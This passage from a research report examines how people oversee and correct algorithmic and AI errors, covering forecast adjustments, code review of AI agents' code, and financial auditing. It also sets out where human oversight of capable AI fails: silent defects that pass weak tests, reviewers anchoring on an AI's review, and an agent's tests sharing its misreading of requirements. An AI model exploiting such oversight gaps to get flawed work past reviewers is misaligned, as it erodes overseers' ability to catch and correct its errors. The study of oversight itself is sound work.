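Always averaging also makes the forecast worse when the algorithm is right. If there is no promotion, the planner has nothing to add and should leave the forecast at 1,000. A planner who expects sales of 1,100 and always averages will enter 1,050. People who always average therefore rely on the algorithm too much when they know something it doesn't, and too little when they have nothing to add.

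In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's prediction for each. They tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight for every product, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, participants also saw which kinds of information the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. Their error fell by 25% because they were better at deciding when to depart from its predictions and how far.

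In a third experiment, participants were told to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for what they alone knew, instead of averaging it with their own prediction. This reduced prediction error by 34%. In the example above, the planner would start at 1,000 and add the whole effect of the promotion, giving 1,200 or 3,000. This removes all of the error in both cases if the planner is right about the promotion and the software hasn't already included it. If it has, the planner would count the promotion twice, so it helps to know what information the algorithm uses.

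Constant weights could also make large adjustments the most beneficial ones in a company's records, even if its staff never removed more than half of any error. A planner who always removes half of the error makes the largest adjustments where the software was furthest off. Those adjustments reduce the error by the most units, but they also leave the largest errors behind.

Not everyone behaves this way. Many of the British GPs either ignored the cancer risk calculator or adopted its figure completely, and Yaniv's more knowledgeable participants gave less weight to distant advice. The hotline workers also did better with underestimates than they would have by averaging each score with their own view in fixed proportions. Under that approach, a score 12 points too low should have discouraged them from investigating more than a score 2 points too low. They may have treated the tool as one source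 among several and relied on the records when these were clear. Unlike participants in an online experiment, they also had training and a child's safety to worry about.

### What people do after a large failure

A large error could also affect how people treat an algorithm's later answers. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on an algorithm after it repeatedly makes the same mistake, and that giving people some control over its output can counteract this.

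It isn't clear that worse errors provoke more aversion. An apparent blunder did little to make people more sceptical in the experiment with photographs of faces. In the experiment with diagrams, the number of failures seems to have mattered more than how surprising each one was. However, neither experiment varied the size of an error in measurable units.

Fildes and Goodwin list a large error in the previous forecast as one reason company planners adjust the next one. This could be sensible if the error revealed a lasting change in demand, but if the error was due to chance, the planner will be correcting a forecast that has nothing wrong with it.

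The most detailed evidence is about large failures that people caused themselves. Petropoulos and colleagues measured each adjustment at the multinational drug company as a share of the software's error, which is the correction fraction. They defined a big loss as an adjustment with a fraction below −1 or above 3, which leaves the final forecast more than twice as far from actual sales as the software's forecast. If the software's forecast was 10 units too low, for example, a planner would cause a big loss by lowering it by more than 10 units or raising it by more than 30. About a quarter of the adjustments were big losses, and fewer than half of all adjustments improved accuracy.

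The table compares what planners did in the month after a big loss with what they did after other adjustments. A very large adjustment is one in the top quarter by size, measured relative to how much forecasts for that product normally vary.

| Previous month | Made a very large adjustment | Had another big loss | Accuracy compared with the software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big loss | 30% | 33% | 12% to 16% worse |
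| Any other result | 23% | 23% | 2% better |

The planners tended to keep adjusting forecasts in the direction that had just proved wrong. Someone who had raised a forecast far too high was likely to raise the next one as well. Petropoulos and colleagues had expected planners to overreact to their latest error instead, for example by lowering the next forecast after predicting too many sales. After a big loss, the odds that a planner would adjust in the direction that corrected the latest error were less than half the odds at other times. Very large adjustments were especially harmful in the month after a big loss, when they made forecasts 33% less accurate than the software's.

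The researchers concluded that planners were probably acting on unreliable information, or misreading it, and continued to trust it after it had failed. They also considered more innocent explanations. A drug company might prefer too much stock because a shortage of medicine is worse than a surplus. That could justify regularly raising forecasts slightly, but not occasional very large changes, and 42% of the adjustments lowered the forecast. Planners might also have known about a real event, such as a new contract, and been wrong only about when it would affect sales. If so, the software should have made unusually large errors when the event took effect, but its errors were smaller than usual in the months after two big losses in a row.

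A big loss needn't be large in units. If the software's forecast is off by only 2 units, a planner who moves it 3 units in the wrong direction has caused a big loss. Big losses are therefore easiest to cause when the software was almost right, so these results are better evidence about unnecessary changes than about correcting large errors. The results may also partly reflect differences between planners. Someone who regularly makes large, mistaken adjustments will have many big losses in a row, even if no single loss affects what they do next.

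## Which defects code reviewers find, and what a large fix costs

A sales planner can correct a forecast by typing a different number, but correcting software is often harder because someone has to rewrite it. Code review is therefore a good place to check whether people leave large errors alone because fixing them takes too much work.

In code review, a programmer proposes a change to a program, such as a new feature or a bug fix. Another programmer, the reviewer, reads the added and deleted lines, comments on them and may ask for corrections. Once the reviewer approves the change, it is merged, or made part of the program. AI agents now write many of these changes, so the reviewer is often overseeing an AI.

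A defect in code can be large because it affects many lines, does a lot of harm, or comes from the program's basic design. A defect can be large in one of these ways and small in another. A misspelt label may appear on 200 lines and harm nobody, while a wrong comparison on one line could let anyone log in without a password. Both are easy to repair. But if a shop's program can store only one address per customer, and the shop needs several, programmers may have to rework every part that uses addresses, even though no single line looks wrong.

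Code has no numerical distance from the correct answer, so researchers can't calculate a correction fraction. Most of the studies below instead measure which defects people find or how many they fix.

### People checking an AI agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible defect in two, and had a silent defect in two. Code with a visible defect failed automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. Code with a silent defect passed the checks, but the researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

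People readily identified the visible defects, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven people in one group and six in the other. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

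The share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the result depended heavily on the particular defect. The experiment varied how visible a defect was, not how severe, and a silent defect can be severe. For example, if the checks don't test refunds, a program that pays every refund twice will pass them.

A visible failure may have made people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are very small, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

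In real projects, many AI-written changes get little visible review. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted changes from coding agents, and bots may have written some of those comments. The other changes may still have been checked, since someone can read a change carefully without commenting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites evidence that many AI-written changes receive no review, but that when people do review AI-generated code, they go through 11.8% more rounds of review.

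The amount of review also depends on which agent wrote the code. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), changes from GitHub's Copilot averaged 3.6 human reviews, while those from Devin and Codex typically received one or two quick ones. These figures don't measure how many defects the reviewers caught.

### What reviewers comment on

Earlier studies of code written by people examined the defects in more detail. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine reviews at a software company and 371 from 23 reviews by students. About 75% of the defects reviewers found were maintainability defects, which make code harder to understand or change but do not affect how the program works. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found the same ratio among more than 1,400 code changes made during review.

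Maintainability defects, which made up 75% of the total, can be small, such as a badly chosen name, or large, such as a badly organised program. At the company, 55% of the maintainability defects concerned the structure of the code. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment that compared two programs with the same functions but different structures. Adding features to the worse-structured program took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer.

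Another category covered larger functional defects that reviewers could not trace to a few lines of code, such as an incomplete feature. The company's reviewers found some of these, but the students found none, probably because their programs were too small to contain any.

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found a gap between what programmers at Microsoft wanted from code review and what they got. Of 873 programmers who answered a survey, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But only 78 (14%) of the 570 review comments the researchers classified were about defects. Of these, 65 concerned logic, such as a wrong condition, and only 6 high-level problems.

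Bacchelli and Bird think the main obstacle is understanding the change. Programmers said that finding defects requires a better understanding of the change than any other purpose of review. Most (82%) said that reviewers who already know the files give different feedback, which many described as deeper and more detailed. A reviewer who doesn't know the program can still spot a misleading name, but may be unable to tell that the whole approach is wrong.

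However, review comments show only the defects that reviewers found. Suppose a program contains 100 small defects and 2 design flaws, and a reviewer finds half of each. Then 50 of the 51 findings are small defects, even though the detection rate is the same for both kinds. Programmers also usually test their code before review, which removes many defects that would make it crash. So reviewers could be commenting on few serious problems partly because few remain in the code.

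### Large changes get thinner attention

A design flaw is more likely than a smaller defect to involve several files, and a reviewer may have to compare them to see it. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 proposed changes that each involved more than one file. The odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7% with each additional file. The number of files measures the size of the change, which isn't the same as the size of a defect.

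Suppose a file in a two-file change has a 50% chance of receiving a comment. In a 12-file change, its chance would be about 29%. Reviewers would comment on more files in total, about 3.4 instead of 1, but would be less likely to comment on the file that contained a defect.

A file's position in the list also seems to affect how it is reviewed. *First Come First Served* (2022) found that later files receive fewer comments, after accounting for other differences between them. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 people in which reviewers were 64% more likely to detect a defect in the first file than in the last.

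Many programmers prefer small changes. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large. It also cites two studies that found review is more effective for smaller changes.

Rahman and colleagues counted how often programmers later modified a file to fix a bug, and found no steady rise with the size of the change. This happened to more than 60% of files in changes of two or three files, 35% in changes of ten files, and more than 59% in changes of over twenty. They suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. But people may also make small changes in code that is already fragile, and a later bug fix is only a rough sign that a reviewer missed something.

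Files that received comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Commenting may still help, since reviewers probably comment most on complicated code, but a busy discussion is weak evidence that a change is sound.

### Reviewers who start from an AI's review

Researchers can measure a detection rate only if they know which defects are present. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 defects in 12 short programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developer worked alone in a third of the reviews, started from a GPT-4 review in another third, and in the rest started from a list of every planted defect, which the researchers presented as an AI's work.

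Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the problems it listed. They reported 11.8 problems on average, compared with 7.7 for those who worked alone, but both groups found a median of 50% of the planted defects. GPT-4's reviews had already listed 42% of those defects on average, so the developers who started from them found few others.

Developers who reviewed code with GPT-4's help tended to focus on the code it had flagged. Across 24 reviews, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines of code, while those with GPT-4's help commented on 371. This resembles the mammography experiments, in which readers missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them.

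Two other developers rated the severity of each problem from 1 (optional to fix) to 3 (serious enough to block the change). The planted defects averaged 2.2, while the additional problems GPT-4 listed averaged 1.6. Tufano and colleagues concluded that the AI's help led people to report more minor problems but did not increase the number of serious problems they reported.

Severity also made no detectable difference to whether developers found a planted defect. This is fairly direct but weak evidence on whether people notice severe defects less often. The two raters agreed only modestly on severity, at least three-quarters of the ratings for planted defects were 2 or 3, and the researchers warn that the study may have been too small to detect real effects.

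Today's AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best one caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging a change. *CR-Bench* (2026) reports that every AI reviewer it tested caught a larger share of high-severity defects than of less severe ones. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that 43.3% of comments from the tool CodeRabbit concerned functional defects, compared with a widely cited figure of 15% for reviews at Microsoft. However, 35.8% of the problems CodeRabbit raised were false alarms.

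A developer who starts from a modern AI's review would therefore probably report more of the serious defects than Tufano's participants did. It is less clear whether they would find any that the AI had missed. The developers who received the complete list usually kept all of it, so they were willing to report serious defects once they knew about them. But reporting took almost no effort, because nobody had to rewrite the programs.

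### When a fix costs more than it seems to be worth

In a real project, asking for a correction has a cost. The author has to rewrite the code, someone has to review it again, and the release may be late. A reviewer who weighs costs and benefits will ask for a fix when

*pL* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the defect is real, *L* is the loss if it stands, and *k* is the cost of fixing it. The left side is the expected loss that the fix would avoid.

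The invented example below compares a small bug that the reviewer is sure about with a design flaw that the reviewer only suspects.

| | Small bug | Suspected design flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is real, *p* | 100% | 10% |
| Loss if it is real and stands, *L* | £500 | £200,000 |
| Expected loss, *pL* | £500 | £20,000 |
| Cost of the fix, *k* | £50 | £30,000 |
| Decision | Fix it | Approve the change |

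The reviewer fixes the small bug but approves the design despite the suspected flaw, although the flaw's expected loss is 40 times as large. In terms of the earlier formula, the reviewer has noticed both problems but removes all of the first and none of the second. This needn't be a bias, because if the numbers are right, rewriting the design would cost £10,000 more than it would save on average.

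The reviewer could also investigate whether the flaw is real. Suppose a day's investigation costs £1,000 and always gives the right answer. One time in ten, it would confirm the flaw and lead to a £30,000 rewrite, so the average cost would be £4,000. That is far less than the £20,000 expected loss from approving the change or the £30,000 cost of rewriting it immediately. Reviewers who think they must either approve a change or demand a rewrite will let too many design flaws through.

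Reviewers will also let too many flaws through if their team pays for fixes but bears little of the loss. Suppose a flaw would cause a total loss of £200,000, and the rewrite needed to fix it would cost £30,000. If the reviewer's team would pay for the whole rewrite but bear only a tenth of the loss, with the rest falling on customers, it would be spending £30,000 to save itself £20,000. It would therefore approve the change even if it were certain that the flaw was real.

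Fixing a design flaw probably takes much more work than fixing most small bugs, since other parts of the program depend on the design. Mäntylä and Lassenius say that larger defects often need additional code or bigger modifications. But they knew of no research linking a defect's type to its severity or the time needed to fix it, so it is an assumption that the work increases steeply for larger defects. AI agents may reduce the difference because they can rewrite code quickly, though someone still has to check the new version.

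The best evidence that the effort of correcting errors changes what people report comes from outside programming. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment described earlier, people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They flagged fewer of the AI's errors when they also had to supply the right answers.

People who had to type in the right figure also wrongly flagged fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to mark a figure as wrong, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors. This fits the cost rule, under which a higher *k* means people need to be surer of an error before they report it. They should therefore drop doubtful reports, some of which would have been false alarms.

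Typing a number takes far less effort than redesigning a program, but having to type one still changed what people reported. The experiment did not vary error size, so it supports the idea that effort discourages correction, but not the further claim that people correct large errors less.

Understanding seems to have mattered more than effort. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules about which emissions to count, even though those rules were on the screen. Like the reviewers at Microsoft, they did worst when they had to understand what the answer was supposed to mean.

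### What later checks can catch

A reviewer is rarely the only safeguard. Automated tests may catch a defect before anyone uses the program. Companies can also release a change to a small share of users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A large defect that a reviewer misses could therefore do little harm, especially if it makes the program fail obviously.

Later checks also make it more reasonable to approve a change with a suspected flaw. Suppose they would catch 90% of such flaws before the main harm occurred, but fixing one at that stage would cost £60,000 because other code had come to depend on it. A real flaw would then cost £74,000 on average instead of £200,000. With a 10% chance that the flaw is real, the expected cost of approving the change would fall from £20,000 to £7,400, which is still more than the £4,000 average cost of investigating first.

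These checks protect against some defects better than others. Mäntylä and Lassenius report that studies comparing code review with testing found no consistent difference in how many functional defects each detects, so tests offer a second chance to catch those that reviewers miss. But tests can't detect bad structure in a program that still produces correct output. A gradual release will reveal a crash within hours, but it probably won't reveal a design that will fail once the company has ten times as many customers.

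An AI can also help as a second reviewer. The best AI reviewer in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after merging the code, although the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody found. The AI reviewers did worse on larger and more varied changes, and some relied on misleading descriptions of what a change did.

Some evidence about the whole process is reassuring. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them and did not find that merged changes from AI agents carried a higher risk of bugs than those from people. However, the comparison covers only changes that projects accepted, and it counts a trivial bug the same as one that shuts down a hospital's records.

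Several imperfect checks can be effective together if they fail independently. If a reviewer misses 60% of serious defects, tests miss 50% and a gradual release misses 50%, only 15% would get past all three. But a design flaw often starts with a misunderstanding of what the program is for. If an AI agent misreads the requirements and writes both the code and its tests, the tests will pass. A reviewer who takes the passing tests as proof that the code works will miss the flaw because of the same misreading.

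## How auditors find and correct large misstatements

Like code reviewers who rely on an AI agent's own tests, financial auditors get much of their evidence from the party they are checking. But auditors pay more attention to error size than most reviewers do when deciding where to look and what a company must correct.

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which report its sales, profits, assets and debts. An auditor from an independent accounting firm then checks whether investors and lenders can rely on them. A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts report and what they should report, whether due to a mistake or fraud. Auditors can't check every transaction at a large company, so they concentrate on material misstatements, meaning those large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. A common rule of thumb puts the threshold at 5% of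 profit before tax, which is £1 million for a company with a pre-tax profit of £20 million.

A materiality threshold is meant to express the severity of an error as an amount of money, but this doesn't always work. An error of £200,000 may matter a great deal if it turns a loss into a profit, and ten such errors in the same direction add up to £2 million. Auditors are supposed to consider both possibilities. Materiality also limits what the law requires of auditors. According to *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, an audit must include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts that have a direct and material effect on the accounts.

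An auditor who finds a misstatement can't correct it directly, because the accounts belong to the company. The auditor can only propose a change, called an adjustment. If the managers agree, they enter it in the accounts, or "book" it. If they refuse, the auditor can either waive the adjustment or decline to give the accounts a clean opinion.

### Searching where the money is

When auditors check a sample of a company's records, they often use monetary-unit sampling, which selects individual pounds instead of individual invoices. Suppose customers owe a company £10 million across 5,000 invoices. The auditor lists the invoices, picks a random pound among the first 50,000, and selects every 50,000th pound after it. The auditor then checks every invoice containing a selected pound.

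An item's chance of selection is its recorded value divided by the sampling interval, up to a maximum of 100%. A £1,000 invoice has a chance of 1,000/50,000, or 2%. A £100,000 invoice spans two intervals, so it always contains a selected pound and gets checked. If the auditor had instead drawn 200 of the 5,000 invoices at random, each would have had a 4% chance.

Splitting a large fraud into small pieces doesn't defeat this method. If the average interval between selected pounds is £50,000, fake invoices worth £150,000 in total will contain three selected pounds on average, whether there are 3 invoices or 150. If the auditor draws each pound independently, the chance of missing all the fake invoices is about *e*^(−*F*/*J*), where *F* is their total value, *J* is the average interval, and *e* here is the mathematical constant 2.718. With the £50,000 interval, the auditor would miss fakes worth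 £50,000 about 37% of the time, £150,000 about 5% of the time, and £300,000 about 0.2% of the time. By the same formula, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of selecting at least one fake invoice when the fakes add up to a material amount needs an interval of about a third of that amount.

Auditors deliberately make larger overstatements more likely to be inspected, but the same method makes larger understatements less likely to be inspected. The table shows the chance of selecting an item whose correct value is £40,000, again with an interval of £50,000.

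| Recorded value | Error | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| £60,000 | £20,000 too high | 100% |
| £40,000 | None | 80% |
| £20,000 | £20,000 too low | 40% |
| £1,000 | £39,000 too low | 2% |
| £0 (missing) | £40,000 too low | 0% |

The more an item is understated, the less likely the auditor is to check it, and an item missing from the records cannot be selected. The largest errors here are the hardest to find because an item's chance of selection depends on its recorded amount. A company that wants to look healthier than it is has a motive to understate its debts and costs, so auditors look for these in other ways. For example, they might examine payments made after the end of the year and check whether the accounts included the bills. Any review that starts from what is recorded has the same weakness. A radiologist who looks only where an AI has left a mark will miss anything the AI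 failed to mark.

Auditors may also fail to recognise an error in an item they select, depending on the evidence and how they interpret it.

### Seeing the client's figure first

Auditors also check totals using analytical procedures. They estimate what a figure should be from past results and industry conditions, then compare their estimate with the client's figure. They investigate any material difference and can accept the figure if there is none.

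Comparing a client's figure with the auditor's expectation works only if the expectation is independent of that figure. Kinney and Uecker (1982) found that experienced auditors showed signs of anchoring in this task, and advised auditors to form their expectations without considering the client's figures. They also found anchoring when auditors judged from a sample how well a company's internal controls were working. The US accounting profession used those results when it wrote its standard on audit sampling.

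Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, tested what happens after auditors form an expectation. They asked 59 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average, to estimate a manufacturer's gross profit (sales minus the cost of the goods sold). The company had reported $20.0 million, a material overstatement of $1 million. All the auditors saw the previous three years' accounts, but only 31 also saw the current figures before making an estimate.

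| | Saw the client's figure first | Estimated before seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected profit | $19.7 million | $18.1 million |
| Average difference from the client's figure | $0.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Identified the real cause | 4 of 31 (13%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |

Seeing the client's figure moved the average expectation about 85% of the way toward it. In one sense this made the auditors more accurate, since the correct profit was about $19.0 million and the average expectation was $0.7 million too high in the first group and $0.9 million too low in the second. A client's figure, like advice from an AI, usually contains some information. But an expectation that follows the client's figure is of little use for testing it. With a $1 million threshold for investigating, a typical difference of $0.8 million would have given the first group no reason to look further.

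In the experiment, a manager instructed all the auditors to investigate. They considered five possible causes of the rise in profit, two innocent and three involving errors, and saw the results of one check on each. The real cause was that the company had not updated its standard costs to match what it had actually spent. Only 6 auditors in the first group ranked the check on this cause as the most relevant, and 2 of them named the right cause. In the second group, 16 ranked it as the most relevant, and 14 of them named the right cause. Like the radiologists who saw an abnormality but misjudged it, some auditors in the first group identified the best evidence but still reached the wrong conclusion.

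Earlier studies cited by Pike and colleagues found that auditors who had seen the client's figure asked for further information about as often as those who had not. Seeing the figure may therefore do harm mainly by affecting how auditors interpret evidence, rather than by stopping them from seeking it. The experiment tested only one misstatement, of about 5%. A much larger one might have looked implausible even to auditors who had seen it first.

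A number that has nothing to do with the client can also influence auditors. Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Probabilistic Inference in Auditing*, asked some auditors whether significant executive fraud occurred at more or fewer than 10 in every 1,000 firms that the big accounting firms audited. They asked others the same question with 200 in place of 10. Everyone then estimated the number. According to Collins, in *Heuristics in corporate decision making*, the estimates of those who saw 200 were about three times as high as the estimates of those who saw 10. The higher anchor was 20 times the lower one, so the auditors rejected much of the difference between the anchors.

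Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker (2021) again found anchoring in a more recent experiment with 85 auditors in Switzerland, reported in *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*. Auditors who already knew about anchoring were less prone to it. Training might therefore help, but these auditors may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. The tasks were also much simpler than a real audit.

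### From a found misstatement to a corrected one

Once an auditor has found and measured a misstatement, it is more likely to be corrected if it is large. Auditing standards require auditors to ask managers to correct every misstatement they find, except trivial ones. Managers who refuse can often still receive a clean opinion if the misstatement is small, but not if it is material and the auditor follows the rules.

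This puts a lower limit on the correction fraction. Let *M* be the materiality threshold and *e* the size of the only misstatement the auditor has found. To get a clean opinion, the company must reduce what remains to less than *M*. If *e* is greater than *M*, the company must therefore correct more than

1 − *M*/*e*

of the misstatement. The table uses a threshold of £1 million.

| Misstatement found | Most that can remain | Smallest share corrected |
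|---|---|---|
| £0.5 million | £0.5 million | 0% |
| £2 million | Just under £1 million | Just over 50% |
| £10 million | Just under £1 million | Just over 90% |

This pattern matches the earlier model where people adjust only to the edge of their plausible range, but the reason is different. The auditor may know the exact answer and still accept a smaller correction, because the rules allow some error to remain. Managers may also prefer to correct a large misstatement in full, since a partial correction would be hard to justify.

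Studies of real misstatements broadly support this. Wright and Wright (1997) examined records from actual audits and found that materiality was the main influence on whether auditors waived an adjustment. But size isn't the only influence. Keune and Johnstone (2012) studied misstatements that US companies had disclosed, and found that managers were more likely to correct material ones when the company's audit committee had more financial expertise. The audit committee is the part of the board that oversees the accounts and deals with the auditor. Both studies measure only whether misstatements were corrected once someone had found them.

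Large adjustments can also meet more resistance. More than two-thirds of US public companies now announce their annual profits before the audit is complete, according to *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments when Companies Release Earnings before Audit Completion*, an experiment with senior auditors. The researchers expected this to put more pressure on auditors negotiating adjustments. A company that has announced a £20 million profit can accept a £100,000 adjustment more easily than a £5 million adjustment, which would mean telling investors that the announcement was wrong. In the cost rule from code review, a larger error raises both the loss from leaving it alone and the cost of fixing it. For auditors, the materiality threshold is supposed to stop that cost from outweighing the loss.

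The rule is hardest to apply to estimates. If a company has counted the same sale twice, the auditor can show exactly how large the error is. But nobody knows how many of a bank's loans will go unpaid. If the managers expect losses of £40 million and the auditor considers anything from £42 million to £60 million reasonable, they can argue over whether the accounts are wrong by £2 million or £20 million. Only the larger figure might be material, so the managers have good reason to argue for the smaller one.

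### When the contrary evidence comes from an AI

Auditors have traditionally challenged an estimate like this by asking a specialist at their own firm for an independent one. Firms have also built AI systems to do this work. Here the AI provides evidence of a human error, so an auditor who distrusts the AI may leave too much of that error in the accounts.

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's complex estimate. Auditors who believed the evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller adjustments than those who believed it came from a human specialist. The difference was greater when the company's managers had based their estimate on relatively objective inputs. Such inputs may have made the estimate look better supported, giving auditors a respectable reason to accept it.

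Suppose a bank should expect loan losses of £60 million but reports £40 million, an understatement of £20 million, and both the specialist and the AI give the right figure. If an auditor would propose an adjustment of £15 million after hearing from the specialist but only £10 million after seeing the AI's estimate, the correction fraction falls from 75% to 50%. The experiment compared sources of evidence, so it doesn't show whether auditors discount the AI more or less as the misstatement grows. If the AI's estimate were wrong, discounting it would make the accounts more accurate.

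This result seems to conflict with the experiments in which people gave algorithms a lot of weight, such as one where GPs moved more than halfway toward a risk calculator's estimate. But the GPs had only their own estimate to defend, while an auditor who accepts the AI's figure has to confront a client and justify the adjustment. The auditor may find a colleague's opinion easier to defend than an AI's output.

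Auditors may also discount AI more when they aren't thinking carefully. Commerford and Holman (2022) argue in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* that auditors probably use whether a specialist is human as a mental shortcut, most of all when they give the evidence less thought. A later study by Commerford and Jenny Ulla suggests that how a firm describes an AI's ability to adapt influences how much people trust and rely on it (Gies College of Business, 2025). The reluctance auditors showed in the 2022 experiment may therefore have weakened as firms have made AI part of their daily work.

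### Wirecard and false evidence

In June 2020, the German payments company Wirecard announced that its auditor, EY, could not confirm the existence of €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of the company's balance sheet. Days later, Wirecard said the money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency that week. EY had approved the company's accounts for years, including large balances of the same kind.

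Wirecard's misstatement was far above any materiality threshold, and any sampling method would have included it, but EY failed to recognize it because the evidence was false. The cash was supposedly in accounts at two banks in the Philippines, but both banks said Wirecard was not a customer and the documents were fake. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that EY had earlier relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly whether it held the money.

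The size of an error gives little protection against a convincing forgery. A bank letter confirming €1.9 billion looks much like one confirming €19 million. An auditor might find the larger sum surprising and ask for more proof, but a forger who can produce one document can often produce another, so better evidence has to come from someone the company doesn't control. Once EY could not obtain reliable confirmation of Wirecard's €1.9 billion, the missing sum was too large to ignore, and Wirecard collapsed within about a week.

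Clients can also mislead auditors without forging anything. *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings* (Luippold, 2009) describes two tactics for keeping auditors away from a deliberate misstatement. Clients can make statements that draw auditors' attention to another part of the accounts, or give them distracting errors to find. After correcting several of these small errors, an auditor may feel that the search has worked even though a more important misstatement remains.

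Even a manager's confident manner can reduce how much auditors check. Management-Issues' *Pulling the wool over the auditors' eyes* describes an experiment in which 67 senior auditors examined an imaginary company. Some heard a manager explain the figures with phrases such as "I am absolutely certain", and others heard "I suppose". Auditors who heard the confident manager relied more on the explanations and ran fewer tests, but only when the company was high-risk, which is when they most needed independent evidence.

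### How often audits uncover fraud

In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, reports on 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Investigators examined the cases between January 2024 and September 2025. External auditors were the first to detect only 2% of the frauds, although 83% of the victims had external audits of their accounts. Internal auditors detected 15%, and tips exposed 43%. More than half of the tips came from employees.

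The 2% figure is a poor measure of the share of frauds that auditors are able to find. Most of the cases involved theft or misuse of an organisation's assets, and the median loss across all cases was $104,000, which would be immaterial at a large company. A tip may also have exposed some frauds before the auditors arrived. The cases come from investigators who chose to report them, so they aren't a random sample and don't include frauds that nobody discovered.

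External auditors did tend to find larger frauds. The median loss was $334,000 for the frauds they detected and $138,000 for those that tips exposed. About three-quarters of the frauds they detected caused losses above $104,000. If half of all frauds caused losses above that amount, external auditors first detected very roughly 3% of the larger half and 1% of the smaller half. These estimates are uncertain because ACFE's breakdown of losses by detection method covers only 1,044 cases.

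The difference may be due to how long the frauds lasted rather than their size. The frauds that external auditors found had typically lasted 18 months, compared with 12 months for all cases, and frauds cost more the longer they continue. A fraud that employees notice in its third month may never grow large enough to draw an auditor's attention. Even if size does help auditors detect fraud, they were the first to detect very few of the larger frauds.

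Concealment probably explains much of this. Only 11% of the cases involved no attempt to hide the fraud. Fraudsters created false physical documents in 39% of cases and false electronic documents in 28%. External auditors are most directly responsible for finding frauds that misstate an organisation's financial reports. These frauds were also the most costly, with a median loss of $1 million, and they went undetected for a median of 24 months.

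The people who can cause the largest losses are often in the best position to hide them. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000 over 23 months, while employees below management level caused a median loss of $50,000 over 8 months. A chief financial officer can approve a false entry, explain it to the auditor and discourage staff from asking about it. So whether an auditor finds a large misstatement depends more on how well someone has hidden it than on its size, although it is hard to leave uncorrected once the auditor has found it.

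## What changes when the AI knows more than its overseer

An auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can ask the bank, and a teacher can mark a test against a list of correct answers. Someone with no legal training has no similar way to check an AI's legal argument. More overseers will be in this position as AI improves.

### The argument from hard cases

Call a case hard if its overseer would probably get it wrong alone. The worry about serious errors then runs as follows:

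1. A capable AI makes most of its errors on hard cases.
2. On hard cases, overseers have no good opinion of their own and would accept a wide range of answers.
3. So a capable AI's serious errors meet the weakest check.

Good evidence supports the second premise. British GPs followed a risk calculator more closely when they were less sure of their own estimates, and junior radiology residents often acted on wrong cancer risk estimates that hardly affected advanced residents. An overseer who finds a very wide range of answers plausible may accept one that's ten times too high as readily as one that's 10% too high.

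The first premise has less support. Developers tend to fix the mistakes people notice, which is a reason to expect that the remaining mistakes are mostly ones people don't notice. But an AI can also fail at things that people find easy. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot's travel plan for someone who could visit Japan only in mid-May. The plan included three cherry blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by mid-May. Spotting that mistake takes no expertise. Such mistakes are probably rarer in newer systems, but none of the experiments below tests whether the remaining errors fall mainly on cases that people find hard.

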